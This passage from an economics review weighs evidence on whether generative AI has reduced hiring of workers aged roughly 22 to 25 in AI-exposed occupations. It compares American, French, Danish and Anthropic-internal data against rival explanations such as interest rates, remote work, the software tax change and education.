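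Brynjolfsson and colleagues particularly worry that young people may be finding exposed jobs at companies outside their sample. Americans have been starting businesses at a much higher rate than before the pandemic, and a sample of established companies would miss any hiring by the new ones. Massenkoff and McCrory's survey covers people wherever they work, including at small start-ups. If the fall in job starts they found is real, hiring by new and small companies has not made up for the weakness at ADP's customers.

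## Do other records of hiring show the same slowdown?

American government records and a French central bank study show employers hiring fewer young people into AI-exposed work since late 2022. Online career profiles show a similar slowdown at American companies that have adopted AI. Two economists found no effect of AI chatbots on earnings or working hours in Denmark, though neither measure would reveal much about people who were never hired. All four sources are independent of the CPS and ADP.

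### American government records

Most American employers report every employee's pay to a state unemployment insurance system each quarter. The Census Bureau uses those reports to build the Quarterly Workforce Indicators, which count workers, hires and separations by age and industry. Lee Tucker, an economist at the bureau, used them in *You're (not) Hired* to follow people aged 22 to 24. Unlike ADP's sample of long-standing customers, these records include start-ups and very small firms.

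They don't list occupations, however, so Tucker scored each industry in each state for AI exposure and examined the most exposed fifth of these combinations. Hires of young workers there dropped sharply right after ChatGPT's release and stayed low. Over the next ten quarters, to mid-2025, employment of 22-to-24-year-olds in those industries fell by 12% after statistical adjustment, while it held steady in less exposed ones. Most of that decline came from the drop in hires.

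The 12% is a fall in employment, so it needs converting before anyone compares it with Anthropic's 14%. If a share $q$ of young workers leaves each month and hiring drops once and for all by a share $c$, employment after $t$ months has fallen by

$$c\,[1-(1-q)^t]$$

If 2% of workers leave each month, hiring must have dropped by about 26% for employment to fall 12% in 30 months. If 4% leave, hiring must have dropped by about 17%. The 17% figure, which is close to Anthropic's estimate, is probably more accurate because about a third of the people in a three-year age group age out of it every year.

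Tucker found that the *rate* of hiring had largely recovered by early 2025. That rate is hires divided by the number of young people already employed, which had shrunk, so it can recover while hiring stays low. If 4% of young workers leave each month and employers make 83 hires for every 100 they used to make, after 30 months they will have 88 young workers for every 100 they used to have. Their hiring rate will then be 94% of its old level (83 divided by 88), even though they are still making 17% fewer hires. Massenkoff and McCrory avoided this problem by dividing job starts by everyone in the age group, employed or not, so their rate doesn't recover just because an occupation has fewer young workers.

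Tucker also separately examined hires into vacated positions and jobs that firms add as they grow. Both dropped abruptly for young workers, compared with older workers in the same industries, when ChatGPT came out. The fall in replacement hiring means that firms were leaving young people's positions empty or filling them with someone older, as well as expanding more slowly.

The main doubt about these results is that they may partly reflect changes that began before ChatGPT. When Tucker compared young with older workers as well as exposed with less exposed industries, employment, hiring and separations all showed some sign of changing course around the start of the pandemic. If young people's employment in exposed industries had already been falling by 2% a year, about 5 points of the 12-point fall would have happened anyway. But a gradual decline wouldn't produce an abrupt drop in one quarter,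 so the earlier changes cast more doubt on the size of the fall than on its existence.

Sorting by industry also misclassifies some workers. A bank's cleaner counts as exposed, and a hospital's programmer may not. These errors would mostly hide a real difference, but they would exaggerate it if office work moved from banks to hospitals, as the ACS figures suggested it might have. Tucker's method would then record a loss in an exposed industry even though the total amount of exposed work hadn't changed. However, the link between exposure and weaker hiring appeared within most sectors, which wouldn't happen if the whole result came from people moving between sectors.

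### Companies that adopt AI

Every comparison so far has been based on which jobs AI could affect or which tasks people give to Claude, and none on whether the employer uses AI. Hosseini Maasoum and Lichtinger (2025) studied employers' use of AI directly in *Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change*, using résumé and job posting data on nearly 62 million workers at 285,000 American firms from 2015 to 2025. They searched the text of job postings for "AI integrator" roles, which are jobs specifically for bringing generative AI into a company's work, and counted any firm that advertised one as an adopter.

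They then followed junior and senior employment inside each firm. Adopters may simply be thriving companies that hire more people of every kind, so besides an ordinary difference-in-differences comparison they used a triple difference. If $J$ and $S$ are the changes in junior and senior employment, it is

$$(J_{\text{adopters}} - S_{\text{adopters}}) - (J_{\text{others}} - S_{\text{others}})$$

If junior employment grows by 2% and senior employment by 10% at adopters, while both grow by 4% elsewhere, the result is −8 points. A general boom at the adopters cancels out because it raises junior and senior employment alike.

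Junior employment at firms that adopted AI began to fall behind in the first quarter of 2023. AI World's summary of the paper reports that junior hiring slowed sharply at these firms while senior employment kept growing. The effect was strongest among workers from the middle tier of educational backgrounds. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) goes further, describing no decline among graduates of the top or bottom tier. If that is right, an average for all young graduates hides differences between the tiers.

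The definition of an adopter is the weak point. A firm whose whole staff uses ChatGPT counts as a non-adopter if it never advertised for an AI integrator. Firms that do place such advertisements are unusual. They are likely to be larger and closer to the technology industry, where companies were cutting back in early 2023 after over-hiring in the pandemic. The triple difference doesn't remove the effect of a cutback that fell mainly on juniors, and Forsythe's work on recessions suggests that cutbacks usually do. People also write their own career profiles, and a new graduate without a job has little reason to keep one up to date.

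The same review cites work by Acemoglu and Restrepo on online vacancies from 2010 to 2018, before ChatGPT. It found that firms exposed to the AI of that period hired more people with AI skills but reduced their hiring overall.

Job postings also show something that a count of hires can't, which is that the jobs themselves are changing. *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand* (2026) breaks down the change in the average AI exposure of job postings, separately for junior, intermediate and senior jobs. If group $k$ of similar postings makes up a share $w_k$ of the total and has exposure $e_k$, the change in the average is

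$$\Delta E = \sum_k e_k\,\Delta w_k + \sum_k w_k\,\Delta e_k + \sum_k \Delta w_k\,\Delta e_k$$

The first sum is reallocation, in which employers advertise more of some jobs and fewer of others. The second is redesign, in which the tasks within the same kind of job change. The third, the interaction, covers cases where both happen together. Reallocation and redesign contributed almost equally to the change in intermediate jobs. For junior jobs, the interaction was also large. Junior hiring grew in some groups of postings while exposure fell, and hiring shrank in others while exposure rose.

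This fits a slowdown in hiring for exposed junior jobs, but it also points to a limitation of the March study. Massenkoff and McCrory gave each occupation a single score for the whole period since 2016. If employers rewrite a junior analyst's job around meetings with clients and keep recruiting for it, the job still counts as exposed. The paper concludes that generative AI doesn't simply shift demand between junior and senior jobs.

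### France

The closest foreign parallel to Anthropic's result appeared in October 2026 on the website of the Banque de France, the French central bank. In *Generative AI*, Bergeaud, Bertheau and three colleagues found that since the end of 2022, permanent hires of young people have fallen more in the occupations whose tasks generative AI can most easily perform or assist. Contract terminations have also declined. The difference in total employment between firms that report using AI intensively and other firms is small and not statistically significant.

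These figures come from the French press. Journal du Net's *Les embauches en CDI des jeunes actifs reculent dans les métiers exposés* (2026) says the study covers more than 1,500 occupations, about twice as many as O\*NET describes. Le Monde Informatique's *IA générative* reports a loss of 75,000 permanent contracts a year among people aged 21 to 29. Journal du Net's *Les salariés en télétravail sont les premiers à être remplacés par l'IA* (2026) reports a 28% fall in junior hires in office occupations. If the 75,000 and the 28% describe the same jobs, French employers had been giving young people about 270,000 permanent contracts a year in those jobs.

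A 28% fall is twice Anthropic's estimate of 14%, but the two may not be comparable. If 28% is the whole drop in those occupations, it includes any general slowdown in French hiring, whereas Anthropic subtracted the change in unexposed occupations to get its figure. The French age group also spans more than twice as many years as Anthropic's.

Terminations fell, although the second Journal du Net headline says that employees who work from home are "the first to be replaced by AI", and replacement would normally mean more contracts ending. As in the United States, people in these occupations are keeping their jobs, and the loss falls on those trying to get hired. Journal du Net also notes that jobs people can do from home overlap with jobs that are easy to automate, so it is hard to know which characteristic employers were responding to.

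Young people in France can also start work without a permanent contract (CDI), on a fixed-term contract, through a temporary agency or as an apprentice. Companies unsure how many clerks they will need in three years might well keep hiring clerks but stop offering them permanent contracts. That would be bad for the clerks, but it wouldn't mean 75,000 fewer jobs.

French companies also don't use AI all that much. DG Trésor, the economics directorate of the French finance ministry, concluded that studies can't yet determine AI's total effect on employment, partly because it's too soon and partly because adoption by firms remains modest. It's a little surprising that hiring fell 28% when adoption is modest. Either the companies that have adopted AI cut hiring very sharply, or other companies cut it too, in anticipation of AI or for some other reason.

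### Denmark

Danish records give the most reassuring result. In *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, Humlum and Vestergaard (2026) linked large surveys on the use of AI chatbots to administrative records of Danes' earnings and hours. Most employers in exposed occupations had introduced chatbot initiatives, workers reported being more productive, and many had new tasks related to AI. Yet using a difference-in-differences comparison, they found no effect on earnings or recorded hours for individual workers or workplaces. The estimates are precise enough that a lack of data doesn't explain the result.

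An earlier version of the Danish study, Humlum and Vestergaard's *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025), used two surveys, from late 2023 and 2024, covering 25,000 workers and 7,000 workplaces in 11 exposed occupations. Many employers had set up in-house models, and staff training was common, so low adoption can't explain the lack of an effect in Denmark.

The conflict with the American and French findings is smaller than it looks. A graduate who never gets an offer has no employer whose payroll could show the loss, so a comparison of workers' own earnings and hours will miss them. The workplace comparison could in principle detect fewer hires, but the effect would be tiny. Suppose that young workers account for 8% of a workplace's hours, and that a 14% cut in hiring has reduced their number by 5% after two years, as it would if 2% leave each month. Total hours then fall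 by

$$0.08 \times 0.05 = 0.004$$

or 0.4%. Any extra hours for experienced staff could easily cancel that out.

The Danish evidence also covers a short period, which Humlum described as roughly the first two years after the technology arrived. The hiring rates in Anthropic's study visibly separated only in 2024. The Danish result is therefore strong evidence that chatbots did not quickly cut the pay or hours of people in exposed jobs, but it is a weak test of whether those jobs became harder to enter. Humlum and Vestergaard warn against looking only at headline employment and wages, and their evidence on people changing occupations fits the more hopeful view that AI may help workers move into better-paid jobs.

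### Anthropic's own staff

National records can show that hiring slowed, but not what managers were thinking at the time. A single company's account has some use for that. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026), which Anthropic published in October, examined how AI had changed work and hiring at the company. Massenkoff and McCrory are the other two authors, so this isn't an outside check on their March study.

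Juniors made up 27% of the people Anthropic hired for technical jobs in early 2025 and 9% in 2026. Their share of all staff in technical departments fell from 21% to 14%. The company tripled in size over the last year, according to *Anthropic发布内部就业报告* (2026), an account of Anthropic's internal employment report by the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻. Сизов (2026) adds in *Anthropic наймає досвічених співробітників та уникає молоді* that technical staff fell from 61% of the workforce to 56%.

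It's easy to hear these figures as a company getting rid of its juniors, so they are worth converting into people. Take an invented starting size of 1,000 employees:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| All employees | 1,000 | 3,000 |
| Technical staff | 610 | 1,680 |
| Junior technical staff | 128 | 235 |

On these assumptions, the number of junior technical staff nearly doubled. The periods don't match exactly, but if the company has grown more since early 2025, the increase would be larger. But juniors' share of the new jobs shrank. Whether Anthropic hired fewer juniors per month than before depends on how much its total technical hiring grew. If that hiring had exactly tripled, 9% of the new total would be as many people as 27% of the old total.

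The core technical teams began discussing needing fewer juniors in January 2026, when groups that used Claude heavily found that it could handle routine coding and debugging. By April, engineering and research teams were systematically giving less weight to lower-level positions. In a survey that month, about a third of machine-learning managers and a fifth of software engineering managers said they had reduced hiring because of AI. Interviewers also wrote more about candidates' autonomy and judgment and relatively less about their technical expertise.

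Some managers at one company said they hired fewer people because of AI. Most of the managers surveyed did not report this, and the timing allows for other reasons. Junior postings fell especially sharply after December 2025, and teams started discussing the subject a month later, but the report measures the decline from early 2025. A company that becomes famous and triples in size can attract experienced engineers who wouldn't have applied before, and it would probably have hired them even without Claude.

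Anthropic is also a poor guide to other employers. By August 2026, AI agents directly supervised by its employees were logging six hours for every hour the employees worked, and Сизов quotes one employee on the constant pressure to move fast and use Claude for everything. Few banks or insurers work like this. Other firms may not follow the same path later, particularly if they lack Anthropic's money or choice of applicants, so the company may not be the leading indicator for the economy that Wilmers and colleagues suggest it could be. "Junior" in these figures also refers to job level rather than age, so they don't show what happened to people aged 22 to 25.

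Anthropic also has an interest in the result. A report in which Claude lets a company triple in size while hiring proportionally fewer beginners is good advertising for Claude. It's also awkward publicity for a company whose chief executive warns that entry-level jobs are disappearing, so Anthropic's incentives are mixed. Its reports have not always matched those warnings. *Anthropic study says job impact is more evolution than apocalypse* (Axios, 2026) described an earlier one as painting a more nuanced picture. But Anthropic chose what to measure and publish, from records that only it holds.

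### Size, timing and country

The estimates of how far hiring fell are closer together than the headline figures, because some of those figures measure employment rather than hiring. The table below makes the estimates as comparable as possible. The ranges for the two employment-based sources assume that 2% to 4% of young workers leave their jobs each month.

| Source | Who | Fall in hiring | Basis |
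|---|---|---|---|
| Massenkoff and McCrory | US, 22 to 25, exposed occupations | 14% | Measured directly |
| Tucker | US, 22 to 24, exposed industries | 17 to 26% | Implied by a 12% fall in employment |
| Brynjolfsson and colleagues | US, 22 to 25, exposed occupations | 23 to 33% | Implied by a 19% employment shortfall |
| Bergeaud and colleagues | France, young people, office occupations | 28% | Press report of the study |

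Anthropic's figure is the lowest, but its margin of error extends to about 28%, which covers most of the others. Some of the spread also comes from differences in dates. Tucker's data stop in mid-2025 and the payroll data run to June 2026, so a slowdown that was still getting worse would look bigger in the payroll data. I wouldn't read the table as four measurements of the same quantity. But if the comparison groups are sound, the table makes a fall of a few percent look less likely than it would from Anthropic's survey alone.

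The sources disagree more about when the slowdown began. In Tucker's records, hires fell as soon as ChatGPT came out, and Hosseini Maasoum and Lichtinger date the change at adopting firms to the first quarter of 2023. In Anthropic's survey, the two lines don't separate until 2024. The survey is small enough to miss a modest early drop, so the larger datasets are more reliable on this point. But their earlier dates are harder to explain by AI doing the work of new recruits, since very few companies were making serious use of a language model by January 2023. The French result doesn't resolve the disagreement, because "since the end of 2022" may only be when Bergeaud and colleagues chose to start measuring.

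The French findings make a purely American explanation, such as the end of Silicon Valley's hiring boom, less likely. They don't rule out causes that both countries shared, such as the rise in interest rates in 2022. Neither the French nor the Danish study found that workplaces using AI heavily had shrunk. Total employment at the French firms and total hours at the Danish workplaces both held up. Counting new hires in Denmark's records by age and occupation, as the French study did, could show whether young people there still found it harder to get hired.

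## Is AI the cause of the slowdown?

AI may well have caused part of the slowdown, but nobody has separated its effect from other changes that affected the same jobs in the same years. Interest rates rose, the tech hiring boom ended, more office work was done from home, and the market for new graduates weakened. *Will AI Replace Juniors?* (2026) reviews the conflicting studies and treats both the size of AI's effect on demand for junior workers and the reason for it as unresolved.

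Massenkoff and McCrory call the hiring result in Anthropic's study tentative and warn that trade policy and the business cycle could obscure the effects of AI. Their sample of young people is too small to test rival explanations separately. Most of the evidence on causes therefore comes from the Stanford payroll study and economists who dispute it.

### Automated and augmented use

If AI is replacing young workers, their employment should fall in occupations where people have Claude do tasks for them (automation), but not in those where people use it for help (augmentation). An ordinary slump in office work would not obviously cause that difference.

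Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested this with the Anthropic Economic Index. They scored each occupation on automation, augmentation and total use. Because these scores overlap, they used one regression to estimate how each was related to the change in employment from November 2022 to June 2026, holding the other two constant. The table shows the difference in employment change, in percentage points, associated with a score one standard deviation (the typical distance from the average) higher. Standard errors are in parentheses.

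| Age | Automation | Augmentation |
|---|---|---|
| 22 to 25 | −9.8 (1.8) | +1.6 (2.1) |
| 26 to 30 | −3.6 (1.3) | +1.0 (1.9) |
| 31 to 34 | −1.7 (1.1) | +1.4 (1.5) |
| 35 to 40 | −1.4 (1.1) | +0.4 (1.4) |
| 41 to 49 | −0.8 (1.0) | +2.4 (1.0) |
| 50 and over | −0.6 (0.9) | +1.5 (0.8) |

Among the youngest workers, a higher automation score is associated with a fall in employment of about 10 points, more than five times the standard error. The fall is smaller in each older age group. Augmentation has no clear link with young people's employment and a small positive link with that of workers in their forties. Later releases of the usage data gave a similar figure for automation at ages 22 to 25, a fall of 8.4 points.

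This is the best evidence that AI is involved, because none of the rival explanations obviously predicts it, but it isn't proof. Even the earliest usage data date from after much of the decline, so slow hiring may have led companies to use Claude rather than the other way round. Tasks that people can hand over to Claude whole also tend to be easy to specify, so a company can instead give them to a contractor abroad or to ordinary software. The regression contains only the three usage scores, so it doesn't show whether the pattern would hold after controlling for education.

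### Knowledge from books and knowledge from experience

Automation might hurt a 23-year-old and spare a 45-year-old in the same occupation because they rely on different kinds of knowledge. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that AI replaces codified knowledge, which people can write down and teach, and complements tacit knowledge, which they pick up through practice. For example, a new accountant knows the rules for valuing inventory, while an experienced one also knows which client's figures need a second look. A language model has already learned the rules from text, so it competes with the new accountant and saves the experienced one time.

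To check this, Brynjolfsson and colleagues built indexes of codified and tacit knowledge. The codified index combines the formal education an occupation requires with subjects and activities people learn in class, such as mathematics, law and analyzing data. The tacit index combines required work experience and on-the-job training with things like mechanical knowledge, coaching and resolving conflicts. Employment grew more slowly for young people in occupations with more codified knowledge, and faster for mid-career and senior workers in occupations with more tacit knowledge.

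The first result only weakly supports the theory. Required education is a large part of the codified index, and once Brynjolfsson and colleagues controlled for the share of workers with degrees, the link with young people's employment was no longer significant. We therefore can't tell from the index whether AI is replacing book knowledge or the job market is bad for graduates in general. The tacit result held after the same control, but it concerns older workers.

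Brynjolfsson and colleagues call these estimates suggestive and say that none of their work measures a causal effect. In a February 2026 note, *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen also asked readers not to treat AI as the only driver of employment. For example, they said the steep fall in employment among young software developers had several causes.

### Interest rates and the hiring cycle

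In *Looking for the Ladder*, Iscenko and Curto Millet (2026) argue that the Stanford result mostly reflects the sharpest rise in interest rates in four decades. Both are economists at Google, which sells AI models and so has some interest in the answer. They found, in more than 238 million American job postings from September 2019 to August 2025, that postings for the most exposed fifth of occupations peaked in March and April 2022. The Federal Reserve began raising rates that March, eight months before ChatGPT came out.

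Exposed jobs are concentrated in industries that Iscenko and Curto Millet consider especially sensitive to borrowing costs and uncertainty. About 38% of workers in the most exposed fifth of occupations are in information, finance, or professional and technical services, compared with less than 2% in the least exposed fifth. Job postings for exposed occupations also fell further than other postings in early 2020, when generative AI could not have caused the drop.

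Iscenko and Curto Millet also show how a general hiring freeze can look like a problem specific to young workers. In an occupation with 100 workers at every age from 22 to 65, a year without hiring or dismissals would shrink the 22-to-25 group from 400 to 300, because 100 workers would turn 26 and nobody would replace them. Every older group would stay the same size, with 100 people aging into it and 100 aging out.

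This objection is serious for any count of young people in jobs, but it applies much less to Anthropic's 14% figure. Massenkoff and McCrory counted job starts, which don't fall when workers turn 26 and leave the age group. A general hiring freeze would have lowered job starts at every age, but they found no decline among workers over 25.

The two sides draw on the same research but disagree about whether AI-exposed jobs are sensitive to interest rates. Iscenko and Curto Millet cite a 2020 paper by Gregor Zens and two coauthors, who found that rate increases do more harm to workers whose tasks are easy to automate. Brynjolfsson and colleagues obtained the occupation-level data behind that paper and found that AI-exposed jobs are, on average, less sensitive to rates. Construction, for example, is very sensitive to rates but has little exposure to AI. Controlling for this sensitivity changed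 their estimate of the fall for the youngest workers from 17.9 points to 17.8.

That control may be weak. The sensitivity scores come from rate changes before 2020, mostly reflect industries that produce goods, and don't account for age. In *You're (not) Hired*, Tucker instead traced how industries had responded to unexpected rate changes. He attributed up to a quarter of the relative fall in early-career employment to these changes, but found no evidence that they could explain the rapid drop in hires. The gap in the payroll data also kept widening after rates peaked and began to fall. Interest rates seem to be only part of the cause.

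Economists at the St. Louis Fed compared the general hiring cycle with AI more directly by relating young people's employment in the CPS to five factors that varied by state and month, including job openings and the number of job advertisements listing AI skills. Unemployment among recent college graduates rose by 1.98 percentage points between April 2023 and December 2025. Using their model, the economists attribute 2.20 points to the fall in job openings and 1.68 to growing demand for AI skills. Together these exceed the actual rise because they also estimate that the contraction of manufacturing lowered graduate unemployment by 1.60 points.

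It is hard to see why fewer factory jobs would help graduates that much, which is a reason not to rely on the exact shares. The AI factor is based on advertisements for jobs that require machine-learning skills. Such an advertisement suggests that a company wants people who can work with AI, not that AI has replaced anyone. The St. Louis Fed economists think this demand hurts young people by raising the requirements for a first job. If AI did lead companies to advertise fewer ordinary jobs, the drop would appear in the model under job openings, as part of the business cycle.

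### The technology boom and the tax on software costs

Technology companies hired heavily during the pandemic, and job advertisements for software developers peaked in early 2022 and then dropped sharply. *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT* (Frank, Javadian Sabet and colleagues, 2026) lists the correction of this boom and a change in American tax law among the likely causes of trouble in exposed jobs. From the 2022 tax year, Section 174 of the tax code required companies to spread their deduction for domestic research costs, including developers' salaries, over five years.

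Under the old rule, a hypothetical start-up that spent all of its $1 million in revenue on developers' salaries would have had no profit and paid no tax. Under the new rule, it could deduct at most a fifth of those salaries in the first year, leaving at least $800,000 in taxable profit and a tax bill of at least $168,000 at the 21% corporate rate. It could deduct the rest in later years, but it needed the cash immediately, so it might understandably hire one fewer junior developer.

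Frank and colleagues present the tax change as a hypothesis and know of no peer-reviewed estimate of its effect on employment. The tax change also can't explain much outside software, because customer service representatives, receptionists and bookkeepers are not research staff and few of them work for start-ups. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues excluded computer occupations, their estimate for young workers was essentially unchanged. When they excluded technology companies, it was only slightly smaller.

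This reply is strong for ADP's customers but weaker for the country as a whole. In the Census Bureau's national survey, young people in exposed jobs fell clearly behind only in professional, information and financial services, the sectors that a technology correction would have hurt most.

### Remote work

Lambert and Schindler (2026) make the most developed case for a rival cause. In *The Broken Ladder*, they argue that studies of AI exposure have largely been measuring the shift to working from home. AI and remote work affect nearly the same occupations. Software developers, accountants and management consultants rank near the top for exposure to both, and electricians and janitors near the bottom. Across 683 occupations, the rank correlation between the two kinds of exposure is 0.77.

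Remote work could discourage companies from hiring beginners because beginners need supervision and learn by being near colleagues. Lambert and Schindler cite research on software engineers in which sitting near coworkers increased the feedback they received by 18.3%, with the largest benefits for younger and newer staff. They express the company's decision as the value of one more junior worker:

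$$V_J = \frac{y - w + \lambda V_S}{r + \lambda + \delta}$$

Here $y$ is the junior's output minus the senior time spent on supervision, $w$ is the junior's wage, $V_S$ is the value of a senior worker, and $r$ is the discount rate. Juniors become seniors at the rate $\lambda$ and leave at the rate $\delta$. Remote work lowers $y$ because supervision takes longer, and it lowers $\lambda$ because juniors learn more slowly.

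Suppose a junior's net output just covers the wage, a senior is worth 100 to the company, and $r + \delta$ is 0.3 a year. If $\lambda$ is also 0.3, the junior is worth 30/0.6, or 50. If remote work cuts $\lambda$ to 0.2, the junior's value falls to 20/0.5, or 40, which is a drop of a fifth without any effect from AI.

Lambert and Schindler tested the idea on 243 million new hires and 407 million job postings in the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia from 2017 to 2025. They estimated how far the junior share of new hires fell after 2022 for each standard deviation of exposure, first separately and then with both kinds of exposure in the same model. These are their results for occupations within states or regions:

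| | Estimated separately | Estimated together |
|---|---|---|
| Remote-work exposure | −1.69 points | −1.42 points |
| AI exposure | −1.34 points | −0.41 points |

The AI estimate falls by more than two thirds, while the one for remote work hardly changes. When two causes go together and a model includes only AI, its estimate absorbs part of the other effect:

$$b_{\text{AI alone}} = b_{\text{AI}} + \rho \, b_{\text{remote}}$$

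where $\rho$ is the correlation between the two exposures in the sample. A correlation of about 0.66 reproduces the published numbers, since −0.41 + 0.66 × (−1.42) is about −1.35. On this account, roughly 0.9 of the 1.34 points belonged to remote work all along.

Lambert and Schindler also looked at whether companies had actually offered remote work. Companies that had advertised remote or hybrid jobs in 2021 and 2022 later shifted away from junior hires and low-experience postings by about 1 to 1.3 percentage points, compared with companies whose jobs were similarly exposed to both AI and remote work. They had no equivalent measure of which companies had adopted AI, so they couldn't test its effect in the same way.

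Brynjolfsson and colleagues replied by adding Lambert and Schindler's remote-work scores to the payroll analysis. This reduced the relative fall in young people's employment only from 17.9 points to 15.2. They also found declines in exposed jobs that people mostly can't do from home, such as bank tellers, file clerks and receptionists. When they copied Lambert and Schindler's method as closely as they could, AI exposure still predicted a fall in the junior share of hires. The results may differ because Brynjolfsson's team defined juniors by age, whereas Lambert and Schindler used job titles and career histories from online profiles.

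A third team, Dominski and Lee (2025), got a result in between. In *Advancing AI Capabilities and Evolving Labor Outcomes*, they used the CPS and measured how much people in each occupation actually worked from home. Their estimate of the decline among young workers barely moved when they controlled for the change in remote work, but it shrank by a third to a half when they also controlled for the level.

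Remote work therefore accounts for anything from a small part of the AI estimate to most of it, depending on the data. For young graduates as a whole, Emanuel, Harrington and Pallais calculate in the New York Fed's blog Liberty Street Economics that remote work explains 64% of the rise in unemployment between 2017–2019 and 2022–2024. Remote work is a weaker explanation for the latest years. It had become a lasting arrangement by about 2023, and it isn't clear why its effect on young people's jobs would still be growing in 2026.

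The two causes may also work together. In *Remote work containerized the office, paving the way for AI*, published in the newsletter Forked Lightning, David Deming argues that the pandemic broke junior office jobs into separate, routine tasks that a machine can read. A manager who has learned to send a 23-year-old written instructions and get a document back can send the same instructions to Claude. If Deming is right, the decline can't be cleanly divided between the two causes.

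### Education

Controlling for education weakens the Stanford result more than any other control. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues compared occupations with similar shares of college graduates, the relative fall for the youngest workers in the most exposed jobs shrank from 18 points to 9. The 9-point estimate has a standard error of 5.3 points, so it is not significant at the usual 5% level. In their other sample of companies, the estimate shrank from 19 points to 6. Also controlling for interest rates and remote work reduced the estimates to 8 points in the first sample and 5 in the second, and neither is significant.

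Which estimate is better depends on why education matters. Students lost a good deal of schooling in the pandemic, and employers may have found recent graduates less well prepared. If so, the control correctly removes harm to graduate jobs that AI didn't cause, and 9 points is the better estimate. But if AI mainly replaces what people learn in college, then having many graduates is part of what makes an occupation vulnerable. The control would then remove some of AI's effect, and 18 points would be closer to the truth.

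It is hard to tell from the data whether AI caused the slowdown, because exposed and unexposed jobs overlap so little in their share of graduates. No occupation in the least exposed fifth has more than 35% graduates, so the controlled estimate relies on a limited set of comparisons.

Separating occupations by the share of workers with degrees helps somewhat to distinguish AI from other causes. In occupations where more than 70% of workers have degrees, young people's employment fell overall, and exposure to AI made little difference. That looks like a problem with graduate jobs in general. Where fewer than 30% have degrees, young people's employment fell in the most exposed jobs and grew in the least exposed, and the difference was visible up to age 30. Disrupted college courses don't naturally explain why there are fewer young clerks and call center workers.

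### The decline before ChatGPT

Frank and colleagues used monthly unemployment insurance records from January 2015 to October 2025 to estimate the risk that someone in a given occupation would be claiming benefits. This risk is usually 20 to 80% lower in exposed occupations than in unexposed ones. That advantage shrank quickly from early 2022 and disappeared in some quarters after 2022. Most of the deterioration came before or soon after ChatGPT's release, and the risk then leveled off although AI kept improving and spreading.

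In another test, exposed occupations seem to do much worse after ChatGPT's release in November 2022, but the extra effect is no longer significant once the model allows those occupations to respond to interest rates. This is a reason to be careful about using ChatGPT's release as a starting date. However, several other things were changing while rates climbed steeply in 2022 and 2023, so the interest-rate term may also reflect those changes.

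Insurance claims miss people who have never had a job, so Frank and colleagues turned to 10.6 million LinkedIn profiles to follow graduates. For each graduating class they calculated

$$\text{gap} = 100 \times \frac{\text{share of exposed jobs} - \text{share of all jobs}}{\text{share of all jobs}}$$

If the class of 2022 took 10% of all the first jobs started in a month but only 9% of the most exposed ones, its gap is −10. New graduates normally have a positive gap in their first months, meaning they take a larger share of exposed jobs than of jobs in general. The classes of 2021 and 2022 did worse than earlier classes at the same stage, and they were already behind before ChatGPT came out. They were also underrepresented in well-paid jobs of all kinds, which suggests the market for graduates had weakened broadly.

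Some of the same evidence fits better with AI as the cause. Graduates whose first jobs were more exposed to AI earned more than others before December 2022, and that advantage was about 70% smaller afterwards. But graduates whose courses had covered more AI-exposed tasks found work slightly faster after ChatGPT's release. Students choose their own courses, though, and the effects were modest.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues accept that employment trends in exposed and unexposed jobs differed before 2022, and tried to measure how much this matters. Using companies with records since 2018, they tracked the gap in young workers' employment between the most and least exposed fifths of occupations. Exposed jobs did comparatively well early in the pandemic, when restaurants and shops closed, and then lost that lead.

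| Period | Change in gap (points) | Position relative to 2018–2019 |
|---|---|---|
| 2018–2019 to mid-2020 | +13 | +13 |
| Mid-2020 to November 2022 | −13 | 0 |
| November 2022 to June 2026 | −17 | −17 |

The total fall from the peak is 30 points. The first 13 undo the pandemic gain, and the remaining 17 take exposed jobs below their pre-pandemic level. The gap was back at its old level in late 2022, but the decline continued for more than three years after that, which a return to normal would not explain.

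This is a good argument against the claim that the decline is only the end of a pandemic boom, but a weaker one against the claim that the decline was already under way for some other reason. The gap closed by 13 points in the roughly 29 months before ChatGPT, or about 0.45 points a month. It then widened by 17 points over 43 months, or about 0.40 points a month. On average, young people in exposed jobs lost ground no faster after ChatGPT than before it. A new cause may have taken over just as the old one ran out, but the rate of decline doesn't show such a change.

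### Does the timing fit AI?

Job postings show the earliest signs of a slowdown in exposed occupations. *Do Job Postings Show Early Labor‑Market Effects of AI?* (2026), by three New York Fed researchers in Liberty Street Economics, uses Anthropic's own exposure scores to compare occupations that score at least 0.2 with all others. Postings for the exposed group began to fall behind before 2022, did not fall behind any faster after ChatGPT's release, and stopped losing ground after 2023.

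| Source | Measure | When exposed jobs began to fall behind |
|---|---|---|
| Liberty Street Economics | Job postings | Before 2022 |
| Frank and colleagues | Unemployment risk | Early 2022 |
| Iscenko and Curto Millet | Job postings | Spring 2022 |
| Tucker | Hires aged 22 to 24 | Right after ChatGPT's release |
| Brynjolfsson and colleagues | Employment aged 22 to 25 | Early 2023 |
| Brynjolfsson and colleagues, within companies | Employment aged 22 to 25 | 2024 |
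| Massenkoff and McCrory | Job starts aged 22 to 25 | 2024 |

Some delay between a fall in job advertisements and a fall in hiring is normal, because companies advertise before they hire and employment takes time to respond. But a delay of a few months can't explain the gap between a fall in advertisements in early 2022 and a fall in job starts in 2024.

AI is a poor explanation for any decline before the middle of 2023. OpenAI did not let other companies build on the model behind ChatGPT until March 2023, and it released a business version of ChatGPT, with promises about data security, that August. Iscenko and Curto Millet point out that almost half of the decline in the Stanford study's two main examples, software and customer service, had happened by June 2023. Even in late 2023, fewer than 10% of large American companies told the Census Bureau that they planned to use AI in producing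 goods or services within six months.

The little evidence available suggests that employers did not cut hiring early because they expected AI to improve. Frank and colleagues cite an experiment in which employers who saw evidence of what AI could do raised their estimates of how much white-collar work it could automate, but did not change their hiring plans to match.

There were probably two overlapping declines. The hiring cycle and the technology correction can explain much of the first, in 2022 and 2023, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues agree that factors other than AI probably explain at least part of it. AI is a more credible cause of the second, from 2024 onward, when companies had usable tools and interest rates were no longer rising. Anthropic's result comes from this later period, so its timing fits AI better than that of most other findings.

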